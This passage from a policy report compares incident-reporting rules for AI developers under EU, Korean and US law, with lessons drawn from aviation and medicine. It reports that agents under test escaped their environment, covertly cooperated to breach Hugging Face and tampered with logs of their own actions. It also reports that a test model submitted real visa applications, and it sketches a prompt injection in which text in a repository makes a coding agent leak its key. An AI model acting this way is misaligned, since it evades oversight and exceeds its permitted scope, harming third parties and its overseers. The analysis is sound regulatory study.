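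Suppose a developer is testing a model it never releases, and the model leaves the test environment and copies a company's trade secrets without damaging anything or accessing personal data. The developer could rely on both the research exemption and the narrow reading of harm to avoid reporting the incident. Yet the AI Office would learn more from it than from many plainly reportable incidents, because developers often run their strongest models internally first, with fewer safeguards. According to MLex, lawmakers and legal experts are already asking whether the Act should be updated to cover risks from models in testing.

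### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission can fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, the maximum is $600 million. In the earlier worked example, with R at 10 and D at 5, a fine of that size would make reporting cheaper whenever the chance of discovery exceeded about 1.6%. But a company deciding whether to report will consider the fine it expects, which could be far below the maximum for a first offence under an ambiguous definition.

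The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. Mätzler, who wrote it, is a lawyer whose firm represents such providers, and recalls a very cooperative approach before August. The AI Office has also opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a channel for companies that build on others' models. Whistleblowers could raise the chance of discovery more than any deadline, since OpenAI employees knew about the German wiki weeks before the public did.

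The AI Office later sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about the summer's break-ins, as Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October. According to the Euronews report, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the AI Office had judged the documents the companies disclosed voluntarily to be insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

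This finding suggests that voluntary disclosure may not be enough. OpenAI and Anthropic had by then published long accounts of their incidents, and OpenAI had let outside investigators examine part of its evidence, but a regulator with a specific legal question still needed more information. It is not known which facts were missing.

The Omnibus gave the AI Office stronger powers over AI systems that a developer builds on its own model. Officials can enter premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and order a company to keep data. A retention order could stop a company from deleting logs after thirty days, as the vendor of the mail assistant did, but only once the AI Office knows there is something to investigate. The right to enter premises is also of limited use if the logs and the engineers are in California.

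On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, adds that the investigations could open in December or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had so far only requested information and was assessing the replies. The Commission wanted to know, among other things, whether the break-ins had affected any EU-based organisations.

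Both companies will probably contest the Act's reach, as lawyers quoted in the press already do (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). They may also object that the July incidents happened before the Commission could impose fines, although Article 55 already applied. People familiar with the plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the Commission takes that approach, it could fine a developer for running an unsafe test without deciding whether the developer had to report the incident.

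## Reporting under cybersecurity and data protection law

An AI vendor that does not have to report an incident under the AI Act may still have to report it under other EU laws, which set deadlines in hours instead of days. The NIS2 Directive covers the security of organisations, the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) the security of products, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) personal data. One event can fall under all three laws, but it can also easily fall under none of them.

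| | NIS2 | CRA | GDPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Mainly medium-sized and larger organisations in listed sectors | Manufacturers of hardware and software products | The controller, meaning whoever decides why and how to use the data |
| Trigger | A significant incident | An actively exploited vulnerability, or a severe incident affecting a product's security | A personal data breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk |
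| First report | 24 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
| Fuller report | 72 hours | 72 hours | Missing details in phases |
| Final report | One month after the 72-hour report | For a vulnerability, 14 days after a fix or other remedy is available; for an incident, one month after the 72-hour report | None |
| Recipient | National incident response team or authority | National incident response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | Data protection authority |
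| Maximum fine, whichever is higher | At least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover for "essential" entities, €7 million or 1.4% for "important" ones | €15 million or 2.5% | €10 million or 2% |
| Publication | Only if the authority decides the public should know | Affected users must hear of it; no automatic publication of the report | None; affected people must hear of it if the risk to them is high |

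### Which vendors and events the laws cover

NIS2 lists cloud computing among its sectors, but not AI model development. The recitals of the European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) confirm that NIS2 applies to software as a service, which is how most vendors sell their assistants. A vendor could still dispute that NIS2 covers its chatbot, because the directive defines a cloud service as access to a shared pool of computing resources, which doesn't clearly describe a chatbot.

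For vendors that are cloud providers, a 2024 implementing regulation defines which incidents are significant. These include the theft of the provider's trade secrets and any suspected malicious act that compromises the confidentiality of data in the service. Such a vendor would therefore probably have to report the theft of model weights under NIS2, whether or not it counts as a serious incident under the AI Act. The same applies to an intrusion like the one at OpenAI in 2023, in which the intruder took details of the company's technology.

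The CRA has a narrower trigger. It counts a vulnerability as actively exploited only if there is "reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited it" without the system owner's permission, so a researcher's demonstration on a test account doesn't count. It is unclear whether an AI model that escapes from a test and exploits a flaw in someone else's product is a "malicious actor", and a manufacturer that wanted to stay silent could argue that the model isn't one.

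Manufacturers must report flaws in old products, including ones they no longer support, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations is your organisation ready for 11 September* (2026). This helps customers who have pinned an old version of a coding tool, but the law firm adds that manufacturers don't have to search their past products for flaws.

The reporting duty began on 11 September 2026, and the Act's remaining provisions apply from 11 December 2027, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*. Those provisions include the fines, so for fifteen months a manufacturer that misses a reporting deadline seems to face no fine under the Act itself. They also prohibit most silent patches. Once an update is available, manufacturers will have to publish a description of the flaw, its severity and the affected product, although they can delay this for a good security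 reason.

Under the GDPR, the vendor's duty to report a breach depends on whose data leaked. A vendor is normally the controller of its own account records, such as names and billing contacts, and must report a breach of them to the data protection authority. When a business customer puts files into an assistant, the customer is usually the controller of those files and the vendor is a "processor", which must tell the customer about a breach but not the authority. The customer has 72 hours to report the breach after learning of it, but may depend entirely on the vendor to find out. Controllers must also keep an internal record of every breach, including those they don't report, which the authority can ask to see.

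### Whether a hosted AI service is a product

A hosted AI service used only through a browser is generally not a product under the CRA. The Commission published guidance on this on 27 July 2026, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Regulating Data* (2026). The test is where the software runs, according to the independent guide cyberresilienceact.eu. Software on the user's device, such as a downloaded app or a browser extension, is a product. The Commission had approved the guidance's wording but not yet formally adopted it when cyberresilienceact.eu described it.

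However, few large AI services are purely hosted. The CRA also covers "remote data processing", meaning a manufacturer's own servers when a product needs them for one of its functions. The recitals give the example of a mobile app that relies on a database its manufacturer provides. DLA Piper's *Cyber Resilience Act the fine line between SaaS and digital products* (2026) points out that this makes the boundary harder to apply. If an assistant has a phone app, the servers behind the app are probably covered, even though many customers use the same servers through a browser. It is less clear whether the CRA applies when attackers exploit a flaw that only browser users can reach.

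The result also depends on who built the model. A developer that sells its own installed coding agent is probably responsible for the servers that run the model, because the agent can't work without them. If a start-up builds a similar agent on another company's model, the agent is still a product, but the CRA's recitals exclude cloud services "designed and developed outside the responsibility of a manufacturer". The CRA might then not require anyone to report an exploited flaw in those servers.

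The CRA defines a vulnerability more broadly than the CVE rules do. Its definition covers any "weakness, susceptibility or flaw" that a cyber threat can exploit, with no exception for ways around an imperfect defence. If attackers use prompt injection against an installed agent, the vendor would struggle to avoid reporting it by calling the weakness a known limit of language models.

### One exploited flaw on a single clock

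Suppose a large vendor sells a coding agent that customers install on their machines. Text hidden in a public code project makes the agent send its stored login key to an attacker. The attacker uses keys stolen this way to copy names, email addresses and billing details from the vendor's servers. The vendor's staff confirm all of this at 09:00 on Monday 5 October 2026 and release a fix on Friday 9 October. The vendor counts as a cloud provider under NIS2 and files its 72-hour reports on the last day allowed.

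| Due by | CRA | NIS2 | GDPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 6 October, 09:00 | Warning that attackers are using the flaw, and the EU countries where the product is available | Warning, including whether the cause looks malicious and whether other countries may be affected | — |
| Thursday 8 October, 09:00 | The product, the general nature of the flaw and the attack, and what users can do | First assessment of severity and impact, with any technical traces of the attack | Kinds and rough numbers of people and records, likely consequences and the response |
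| 23 October | Full description, severity, impact, the fix and anything known about the attacker | — | — |
| 8 November | — | Detailed description, likely root cause and measures taken | — |
| No fixed hour | Tell affected users | Tell customers, where appropriate | Tell affected people, if the risk to them is high |

The vendor must send the authorities seven reports, three of which are due at the same hour on Thursday. If the leak also counts as a severe incident under the CRA, the vendor could have to send three more.

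Small changes to the scenario would remove most of these reporting duties. If customers used the agent only in a browser, the vendor would not have to file the three CRA reports. If a researcher had found the flaw and there were no sign of an attack, the vendor would not have to report under any of the three laws. The vendor of the hypothetical mail assistant would not have to report either, because it found no abuse in its logs, even though the logs didn't cover the first nineteen days.

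The reporting periods may also start at different times. If staff knew on Monday that attackers were using the flaw but learned only on Wednesday that personal data had been taken, the GDPR deadline would move to Saturday. This is fair to a vendor that is still investigating, but it also rewards a vendor that puts off checking whether personal data was taken.

### Facts that no report has to contain

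The reports in this example would tell the authorities a good deal about the damage and rather little about the AI. None of the three laws specifically requires the vendor to state:

- which model and version the agent was running
- the text that misled it, and whether its written reasoning showed any suspicion
- which tools and credentials it could use, and whether it asked the user before acting
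- how often the same attack works when someone repeats it
- how far back the logs go, and whether anyone had reported the flaw before

A careful vendor might put some of this under "root cause", and an authority can ask follow-up questions. But even if two vendors both complied, a researcher might not be able to tell whether they had suffered the same attack. The AI Act's Code of Practice does call for the inputs behind a model's behaviour, but only from signatories and only for serious incidents.

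The missing log dates matter most for judging completeness, and regulators could ask for them with one extra field. EU data protection authorities have drafted a common template for breach reports, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Data Protection Update* (2026), and the field could be added there.

### The proposed single entry point

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed that companies file their incident reports in one place. Lewis Silkin, a law firm, explains that ENISA would run the system and that one submission could count towards reporting duties under several laws, including NIS2 and the GDPR. The CRA already has its own platform, through which a manufacturer reports to ENISA and the national incident response team at the same time.

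The proposal is not yet law. It is part of the Digital Omnibus, which is separate from the AI Omnibus that took effect in July 2026. According to a note by the Council of the EU (2026), written after 11 June, the Council's presidency was still revising a compromise text for national governments to discuss.

A single form should make reporting easier, and the vendor in the example could file its three Thursday reports together. It wouldn't by itself make any more incidents reportable. The Commission also proposed to extend the GDPR deadline from 72 to 96 hours and to require reports only when the risk to people is high. Vendors might then not have to report a leak of names and business email addresses. Authorities would receive many fewer trivial reports, but they would also miss small breaches that reveal a pattern at one vendor. Lewis Silkin's list of the laws involved doesn't include the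 AI Act, so an AI developer might still have to report separately to the AI Office.

### Anthropic's 21 days in South Korea

South Korea also has a 72-hour rule, and an intrusion at Anthropic in October 2026 is testing it. Cathedral, a US security start-up, had AI agents look for ways into the company, and they got in through flaws in third-party business software. *앤트로픽서 국내 기업 계정 100여 건 유출* (서 and 최, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the press the intrusion took place on 8 October, and that the company became aware of it and cut off access on 10 October.

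Anthropic reported the breach to South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission on 31 October, 21 days after learning of the intrusion. It told customers on 7 November, 28 days after learning of it. These dates come from *앤트로픽, 정보 유출 인지 21일 뒤 신고…'72시간 의무' 위반 논란* (서 and 최, 2026), which draws on Anthropic's email to customers. Anthropic did not answer the reporters' questions about the delay.

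The exposed data included names, email addresses, account numbers, price plans and spending on Claude Enterprise, the version of Claude for large organisations. Anthropic says that Cathedral did not reach customers' conversations, source code or model weights. *새 모델 내놓은 앤트로픽, 개인정보 유출 조사 받는다* (이, 2026) reports that Anthropic also says it has found no evidence that anyone else used the flaw, and that Cathedral broke the rules of Anthropic's vulnerability programme by not disclosing everything it had done. Cathedral confirmed in writing that it had deleted the data.

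On 9 November the regulator put the number of affected Korean business accounts at about 100. The next day it opened a formal investigation into what happened, how much data leaked and whether Anthropic broke the law (안 and 서, 2026, *개보위, 앤트로픽 개인정보 유출 사고 정식 조사 착수*). No outcome is public yet. The number of affected accounts is also uncertain, because *앤트로픽 기업 계정 정보 유출 후폭풍* (최, 2026) describes the figure as about 100 companies, each of which could have many users. Anthropic doesn't publish how many Korean companies use the service, so outsiders can't work out the share affected.

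Anthropic's best defence is probably that the 72 hours start when a company learns of a leak of personal data, and an intrusion is not always a leak. It may have needed time to find out what Cathedral had copied and which countries were involved. But *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that by 26 October Anthropic had publicly confirmed that the researchers reached customers' business contact information. Even if the 72 hours started only that day, they ended before 31 October, unless Anthropic did not yet know that Korean customers were among those affected. The defence is weaker for the duty to notify the people affected, which 서 and 최 report can also start when a company learns of a possible leak.

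In South Korea, the maximum fine is 30 million won for reporting late to the regulator and another 30 million for telling the people affected late, or roughly $40,000 in total. In 2023 the regulator fined OpenAI only 3.6 million won, about $2,500, for failing to report a ChatGPT leak within the 24 hours then required.

Nobody has published what reporting cost Anthropic, but even a low estimate exceeds the fine. If lawyers, notices and lost sales came to 300 million won, the earlier cost model implies that a company considering only this cost and the fine would stay silent unless the chance of discovery exceeded 300 / (300 + 60), or 83%. This ignores any loss of trust from concealment. In Anthropic's case the chance was close to 100%, because Cathedral had prepared a report for publication. A company in that position can still gain from delay, because it gets several weeks to investigate and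 prepare its account in exchange for the fine.

The regulator can impose far larger penalties for the breach itself. In July 2026 it fined the telecoms company KT 53.979 billion won over a leak of personal data, according to *개인정보위, 개인정보 유출사고 KT 제재처분 발표* (이, 2026). That is about 1,800 times the maximum fine for one late report. A company that fears such a penalty has a strong reason not to report, because reporting would start an investigation, and the fine for lateness is much too small to outweigh that reason. The regulator could correct this without a new deadline by reducing the penalty for a breach when the company reported it on time.

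## Reporting under US state laws and federal demands

In the United States, reporting duties specific to AI developers come from state laws. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 require developers of the most powerful models to report a "critical safety incident", and Arnold and Llerena note that all three define the term identically. A developer that decides an event falls outside the definition therefore has nothing to report under any of them. Since October 2026, federal officials have demanded much broader reporting, but no federal rule requires it.

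### The terms of the state laws

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main terms are these:

| | SB 53 |
|---|---|
| Who reports | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations |
| Deadline | 15 days from discovering the incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
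| Recipient | California's Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour notice, a suitable authority such as the police |
| Contents | The date, why the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model |
| Confidentiality | Exempt from the state's public records law, but officials may pass reports to the legislature, the governor, other state agencies and the federal government |
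| Penalty | Up to $1 million per violation, for developers with annual revenue above $500 million |

The computing threshold leaves out most AI vendors, including nearly all that build products on another company's model. A smaller developer above the threshold has to report but faces no fine under the law if it doesn't.

A report can be very short. It doesn't have to name the victim or say when the developer noticed the incident. A developer that learns more afterwards "may file an amended report" but isn't required to. The state's file could therefore lack facts that emerge late, such as the deletion of a victim's records in one of Anthropic's cases.

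Large developers must also send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses. The state could learn about near misses from them, though it will learn less from developers that do little assessment.

New York set a shorter deadline. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, her office announced that developers would have 72 hours to report an incident after determining that it had occurred. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

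### What counts as a critical safety incident

The shared definition has four categories:

1. Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or copies them without permission, and this "results in death or bodily injury".
2. A catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

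SB 53 sets a very high threshold for catastrophic risk. A model must pose a foreseeable risk of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model must also either give expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user.

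Under these state laws, a developer would not have to report the theft of a leading model's weights until somebody was hurt, even if the thief sold them to a foreign government. The EU's Code of Practice gives signatories five days to report the same theft. The state laws also would not require a vendor to report that a stranger had used its AI assistant to take a customer's files, even if the vendor had trained the model itself. The vendor might still have to notify people under the ordinary data breach laws that every state has.

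The definition also limits what employees can safely reveal. SB 53 protects covered employees who have reasonable cause to believe that their employer has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. An OpenAI employee who wanted to report the agents' posts on the German wiki might have struggled to show reasonable cause for either belief.

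### The Hugging Face breach under the fourth category

No published account describes a death or injury in the Hugging Face breach, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only the fourth category could apply. In July 2026, Arnold and Llerena used the information then public to check the breach against each element of that category.

They thought the models might have deceived OpenAI, because the models got round its restrictions and tried to complete its test with stolen information. But the models could also have been using every available means to solve the task, and nobody outside OpenAI knew whether they had tried to hide what they were doing. The evidence of deception has since become much stronger. In August, *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) described how the agents had covertly cooperated before the attack. METR and Redwood then found that agents had tried to tamper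 with the logs of their own actions, which is hard to explain as just an attempt to solve the task.

The next element is that the deception happened outside a test designed to elicit it. Arnold and Llerena consider this arguably met, because OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack and had not planned an attack on a real company. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* supports them, stating that nobody had instructed the agents to target Hugging Face. OpenAI could object that it had set out to elicit hacking, but this seems weak because the behaviour the law refers to is deceiving the developer.

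Increased catastrophic risk is the hardest element to establish. Arnold and Llerena argue that a breach with limited financial harm and no injuries falls far short of mass casualties or a billion-dollar loss. They add that autonomous hacking makes a model more dangerous, but that most improvements in its abilities do too. However, SB 53 lists unsupervised cyberattacks and evading a developer's control among the ways a model could cause a catastrophe, and the agents did both.

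Much depends on the baseline for measuring the increase in risk, which the law doesn't specify. The breach showed a large increase over the risk OpenAI believed existed before the test. But if the baseline is what similar models could already do, the breach may only have revealed an existing danger.

California officials have said that the breach did not meet the state's reporting threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. OpenAI, which is based in California, did notify the EU authorities of the same breach.

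### Why the test produces few reports

Developers often can't tell whether an incident meets the fourth category until they have investigated it. OpenAI matched its evidence with Hugging Face's on 20 July. If the 15 days began then, they ended on 4 August, about three weeks before METR and Redwood published their findings about the logs.

But the 15 days start when a developer discovers a "critical safety incident", so it can argue that they don't start until it knows about the deception and the increased risk. If the developer never examines whether its model was hiding anything, the 15 days may never start, even if it knows every detail of the break-in. Arnold and Llerena object that a law shouldn't require a developer to have this information before reporting, because reports are supposed to produce it.

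An incident also has to meet every element to be reportable. Suppose a developer's lawyers estimate the chances of meeting three elements at 70%, 80% and 20%. If the three are independent, the chance that the incident is reportable is 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.2, or about 11%. The lawyers can then advise in good faith that the incident is probably not reportable, and the developer can stay silent with little legal risk.

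The fine hardly changes the calculation. In the earlier example, reporting costs $10 million, and concealment adds another $5 million in lost trust if it is discovered. Without a fine, reporting is cheaper only if the chance of discovery exceeds 67%. A $1 million fine lowers that threshold to 63% if the fine is certain after discovery, and to about 66% if the chance of the fine is 11%.

There is a reasonable case for a narrow definition, because developers deliberately provoke bad behaviour in tests and an agency could not read a report on each of the tens of thousands of episodes now under investigation. But the exception for tests designed to elicit deception deals with much of that problem, and the high threshold for harm is harder to justify when a report can be a few sentences long.

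### The demand of 9 October

On 8 October 2026 Anthropic told the State Department that one of its test models had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public website, one in May and 19 in August. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) explains that the model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of the form, but found the real one when the copy failed to load. The department processed none of the applications.

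Anthropic also told the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force that President Trump had announced a few days earlier. The Force's leaders responded on 9 October with a statement that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and that the process was "not optional". *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) printed the statement in full. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, described the demand as a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over AI firms.

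The federal demand is far broader than the state laws. For example, submitting twenty incomplete visa applications injured nobody and would almost certainly not count as a critical safety incident in California.

Its legal basis is weak. The Force cited a "memorandum of understanding" with the leading developers, which appears to be the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Trump signed it on 29 September with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes its four commitments: internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee. None of these requires developers to tell the government about an incident.

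Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called the commitments "morally binding" and that the White House announced no way to enforce them. The Force nevertheless applied its demand to all AI companies, including non-signatories such as Microsoft.

A company trying to comply would soon run into gaps:

- **Definition.** The statement doesn't say what an incident is, so it could mean a break-in, a jailbreak or a chatbot's bad advice.
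- **Deadline.** "Immediately" could run from the event, from the first alert or from the end of an investigation. Anthropic had discovered the incidents in late September, so it took roughly one to two weeks to tell the government, and nobody can say whether that was late.
- **Penalty.** The Force warned that it would not tolerate "delayed notification", but Curi and colleagues note that it did not explain what would happen to a company that stayed silent.

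Companies may still comply with an informal demand, because the officials behind it influence government contracts and investigations. But a company that can't tell what officials expect may report whatever seems politically wise, which would make its reports a poor basis for counting incidents.

### A definition without a duty

The Force held its first formal meeting on 15 October and put Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, in charge of building a reporting system for breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the Force discussed no new laws or rules. It has 120 days, ending on 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology.

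The next day, three federal agencies (NIST, NSA and CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which does contain definitions. It defines a "control incident" as one in which AI agents take significant, uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures, even if nobody outside the company is harmed. It defines a near miss as an event that carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. OpenAI's warnings in May and June would probably have qualified as one or the other.

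This is a much better test than the states' for learning about failures early. Staff can apply it soon after an alert, because they don't need to establish deception or estimate the risk of a catastrophe. But it excludes actions caused by prompt injection, on the grounds that an attacker ordered them, so it wouldn't cover most thefts of customers' data through an AI assistant.

The document lists "Notify Government" among its ten practices, but all ten are voluntary. The federal definition therefore creates no duty to report, and the separate federal demand doesn't include a definition. At the end of November, *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) stated that companies still decide how, when and what to report.

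The Force may also be trying to reduce the legal risk of reporting. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, an undated page from a software vendor, says the Force has urged agencies to limit the regulatory liability of companies that report critical incidents. This is weak evidence, and an agency could ignore the advice.

### Federal attempts to override the states

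Congress has tried before to override state AI laws, but Duball describes it as deadlocked, with Trump still opposed to federal AI legislation. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state statute, so the three laws stand unless a court strikes them down or Congress overrides them.

SB 53 also allows the Office of Emergency Services to let developers comply with a federal reporting standard instead of the state's, if the federal standard is at least roughly as strict. The Force's statement is very unlikely to qualify without a definition or a deadline.

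### Subpoenas, investors and critical infrastructure

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can obtain information that companies have not volunteered. In mid-October, it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. CBS News reported that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. According to Axios, the FTC later also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.

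The FTC is using its general power over unfair or deceptive practices, which doesn't create a deadline for reporting incidents. That power is better suited to punishing a company for a misleading account of an incident than for failing to disclose one. Subpoenas do raise the chance that a concealed incident is discovered, at least at the companies that receive them.

They may also make companies more cautious about reporting. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, helps lead the Super Intelligence Force, so a company that reports an incident to the Force is also telling the head of an agency that may be investigating it.

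Private lawsuits also make disclosure riskier for vendors. Duball cites a class action over the Hugging Face breach, in which the plaintiffs allege that OpenAI broke California's computer fraud law. OpenAI's own published account of the breach could help them.

A 2023 Securities and Exchange Commission rule also requires listed companies to tell investors about a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, or important to a reasonable investor. For companies as large as Google and Microsoft, few incidents will be material. The rule concerns threats to a company's own systems and information, so it fits poorly when the company's model breaks into someone else's systems. Anthropic would come under the rule if it completes its planned stock market listing. Its prospectus already warns of "significant and unpredictable legal claims", but investors can't learn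 from a general warning whether a particular incident has happened.

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which Congress passed in 2022, requires covered organisations to report a substantial cyber incident within 72 hours and a ransom payment within 24 hours. These duties begin only when CISA's final rule takes effect. CISA proposed a rule in April 2024, missed its October 2025 deadline for the final version and moved its target to May 2026. An AI vendor that supplies a covered sector should check the rule's current status and whether the vendor itself counts as a covered organisation.

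### Reports the public can read

The public has seen no incident reports or summaries under the state AI laws. California exempts the reports from its public records law, and the state's Office of Emergency Services doesn't have to produce its first annual summary of anonymised, combined information until 2027. New York's reporting duty has not yet begun.

California's first summary could well contain no incidents. Officials have said that even the Hugging Face breach fell below the reporting threshold, so a count of zero would not mean that there were no break-ins in 2026.

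## Choosing rules that make reporting worthwhile

Most of the laws described so far require a vendor to report its own incidents to an authority that can punish it, and the duty often applies only after someone has been harmed. Other industries have tried different arrangements, and some have measured the results.

### Aviation's reports to NASA

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles Airport, near Washington, hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), another airline's crew had made the same mistake at the same place six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

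The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a reporting programme in 1975. It promised to waive discipline in most cases, but after six months it had received no reports, according to *Secret is safe*, an article by the pilots' association AOPA. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. Eisenbraun (1980), in *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*, adds that they remembered an earlier FAA study of near-collisions and believed the agency had manipulated or left out their data.

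In April 1976 the space agency NASA, which can't punish pilots, took over as the recipient. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes how the Aviation Safety Reporting System handles a report:

1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or anyone else in aviation sends NASA an account of what went wrong.
2. Two analysts screen it within five working days. If it describes a hazard, they can alert whoever is able to fix it.
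3. NASA removes all identifying details, returns the strip with the reporter's name as proof of filing, and destroys the original.
4. If the FAA learns of the violation in some other way, the pilot can use the strip to avoid a fine or a suspension.

The pilot gets this protection only if the violation was inadvertent and involved no crime, accident or lack of competence. The pilot must also have filed the report within 10 days and had no violations in the previous five years.

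NASA received about 400 reports a month at first and 8,846 in February 2026. It has collected more than 2.3 million reports and issued over 8,150 alerts. Both programmes offered a waiver, so the change of recipient probably explains much of the difference. The comparison is imperfect because the FAA also promised anonymity and negotiated with pilots' organisations before the second attempt.

Parts of the aviation scheme would not carry over to AI. Thousands of crews fly similar routes, so removing names from a report hides who filed it, but so few companies develop frontier models that readers could often guess which one had filed. AI developers also fear lawsuits and lost customers, which a regulator's waiver doesn't prevent. And NASA's system excludes accidents and crimes, so a report that a model broke into another company's systems might not qualify for protection. The aviation scheme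 is therefore a better guide to handling near misses, and to protecting employees who report them, than to handling incidents with a victim.

### Unreported drug reactions and hospital errors

In medicine, researchers have estimated how many harmful drug reactions go unreported. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that looked intensively for such reactions and then checked how many had reached the official reporting system. In the median study, 94% had not, and in the middle half of the studies the figure ranged from 82% to 98%.

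That range makes a count of reports very hard to interpret. If 82% of reactions go unreported, each report represents about six reactions, but if 98% do, it represents 50. Doctors didn't reliably report serious reactions either. In general practice, the median underreporting rate was 95% for all reactions and 80% for more serious ones. In hospitals, it was 95% even for serious reactions.

Doctors have to suspect that a drug caused a symptom before they can report it. An AI vendor may have a log of exactly what its model did, so its reports could be much more complete. But the vendor has more to lose by reporting than a doctor does, because it is reporting on its own product.

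A legal duty to report seems to increase reporting. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) compares two systems that covered New York hospitals. The state's mandatory system recorded 11,028 harmful events between 1998 and 2003, while a national voluntary system received 176 reports from the state over a similar period. Part of this gap is probably due to the voluntary system's narrower criteria, which covered only events that led to death, permanent harm or severe temporary harm. But a ratio of 63 to one is hard to explain by that difference alone.

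### Cruise's incomplete crash reports

The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving since 2021. Dixon and Frase note that NHTSA investigated 42 crashes that probably involved driver assistance between 2016 and 2021, and recorded 522 crashes involving automated driving in the two years after it introduced the requirement. The requirement clearly brought in cases NHTSA would otherwise have missed, although more such cars were on the road by then and the earlier figure counts investigations rather than reports.

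A duty to report doesn't guarantee a complete report. On 2 October 2023 a car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Cruise's first written reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) described the collision but left out the dragging. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million. It later admitted to filing a false report and agreed to a criminal fine of $500,000.

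The fines were small for a company of that size, and losing the permits probably hurt it more. An AI developer doesn't need a permit to run tests, so authorities have nothing similar to suspend. The crash also happened on a public street, with a victim and with video that officials could compare with the written account. When a model breaks into an obscure server, the developer may hold the only good record.

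### Breach notification and identity theft

US states passed laws at different times requiring companies to tell people about leaks of their personal data, which let economists compare states with and without these laws. Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti did so in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (2011), using identity theft complaints to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009. They estimated that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1% on average.

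This effect is modest, but it is a reduction in actual harm, which few studies of reporting rules can show. People whose data has leaked can watch their accounts or block new credit in their name. A company whose confidential files leaked through an AI assistant has fewer ways to limit the damage, so notification might help it less. No one keeps a count of harm from AI incidents comparable to the identity theft complaints, so a similar study of AI reporting laws would be difficult.

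### Reporting harm or warning signs

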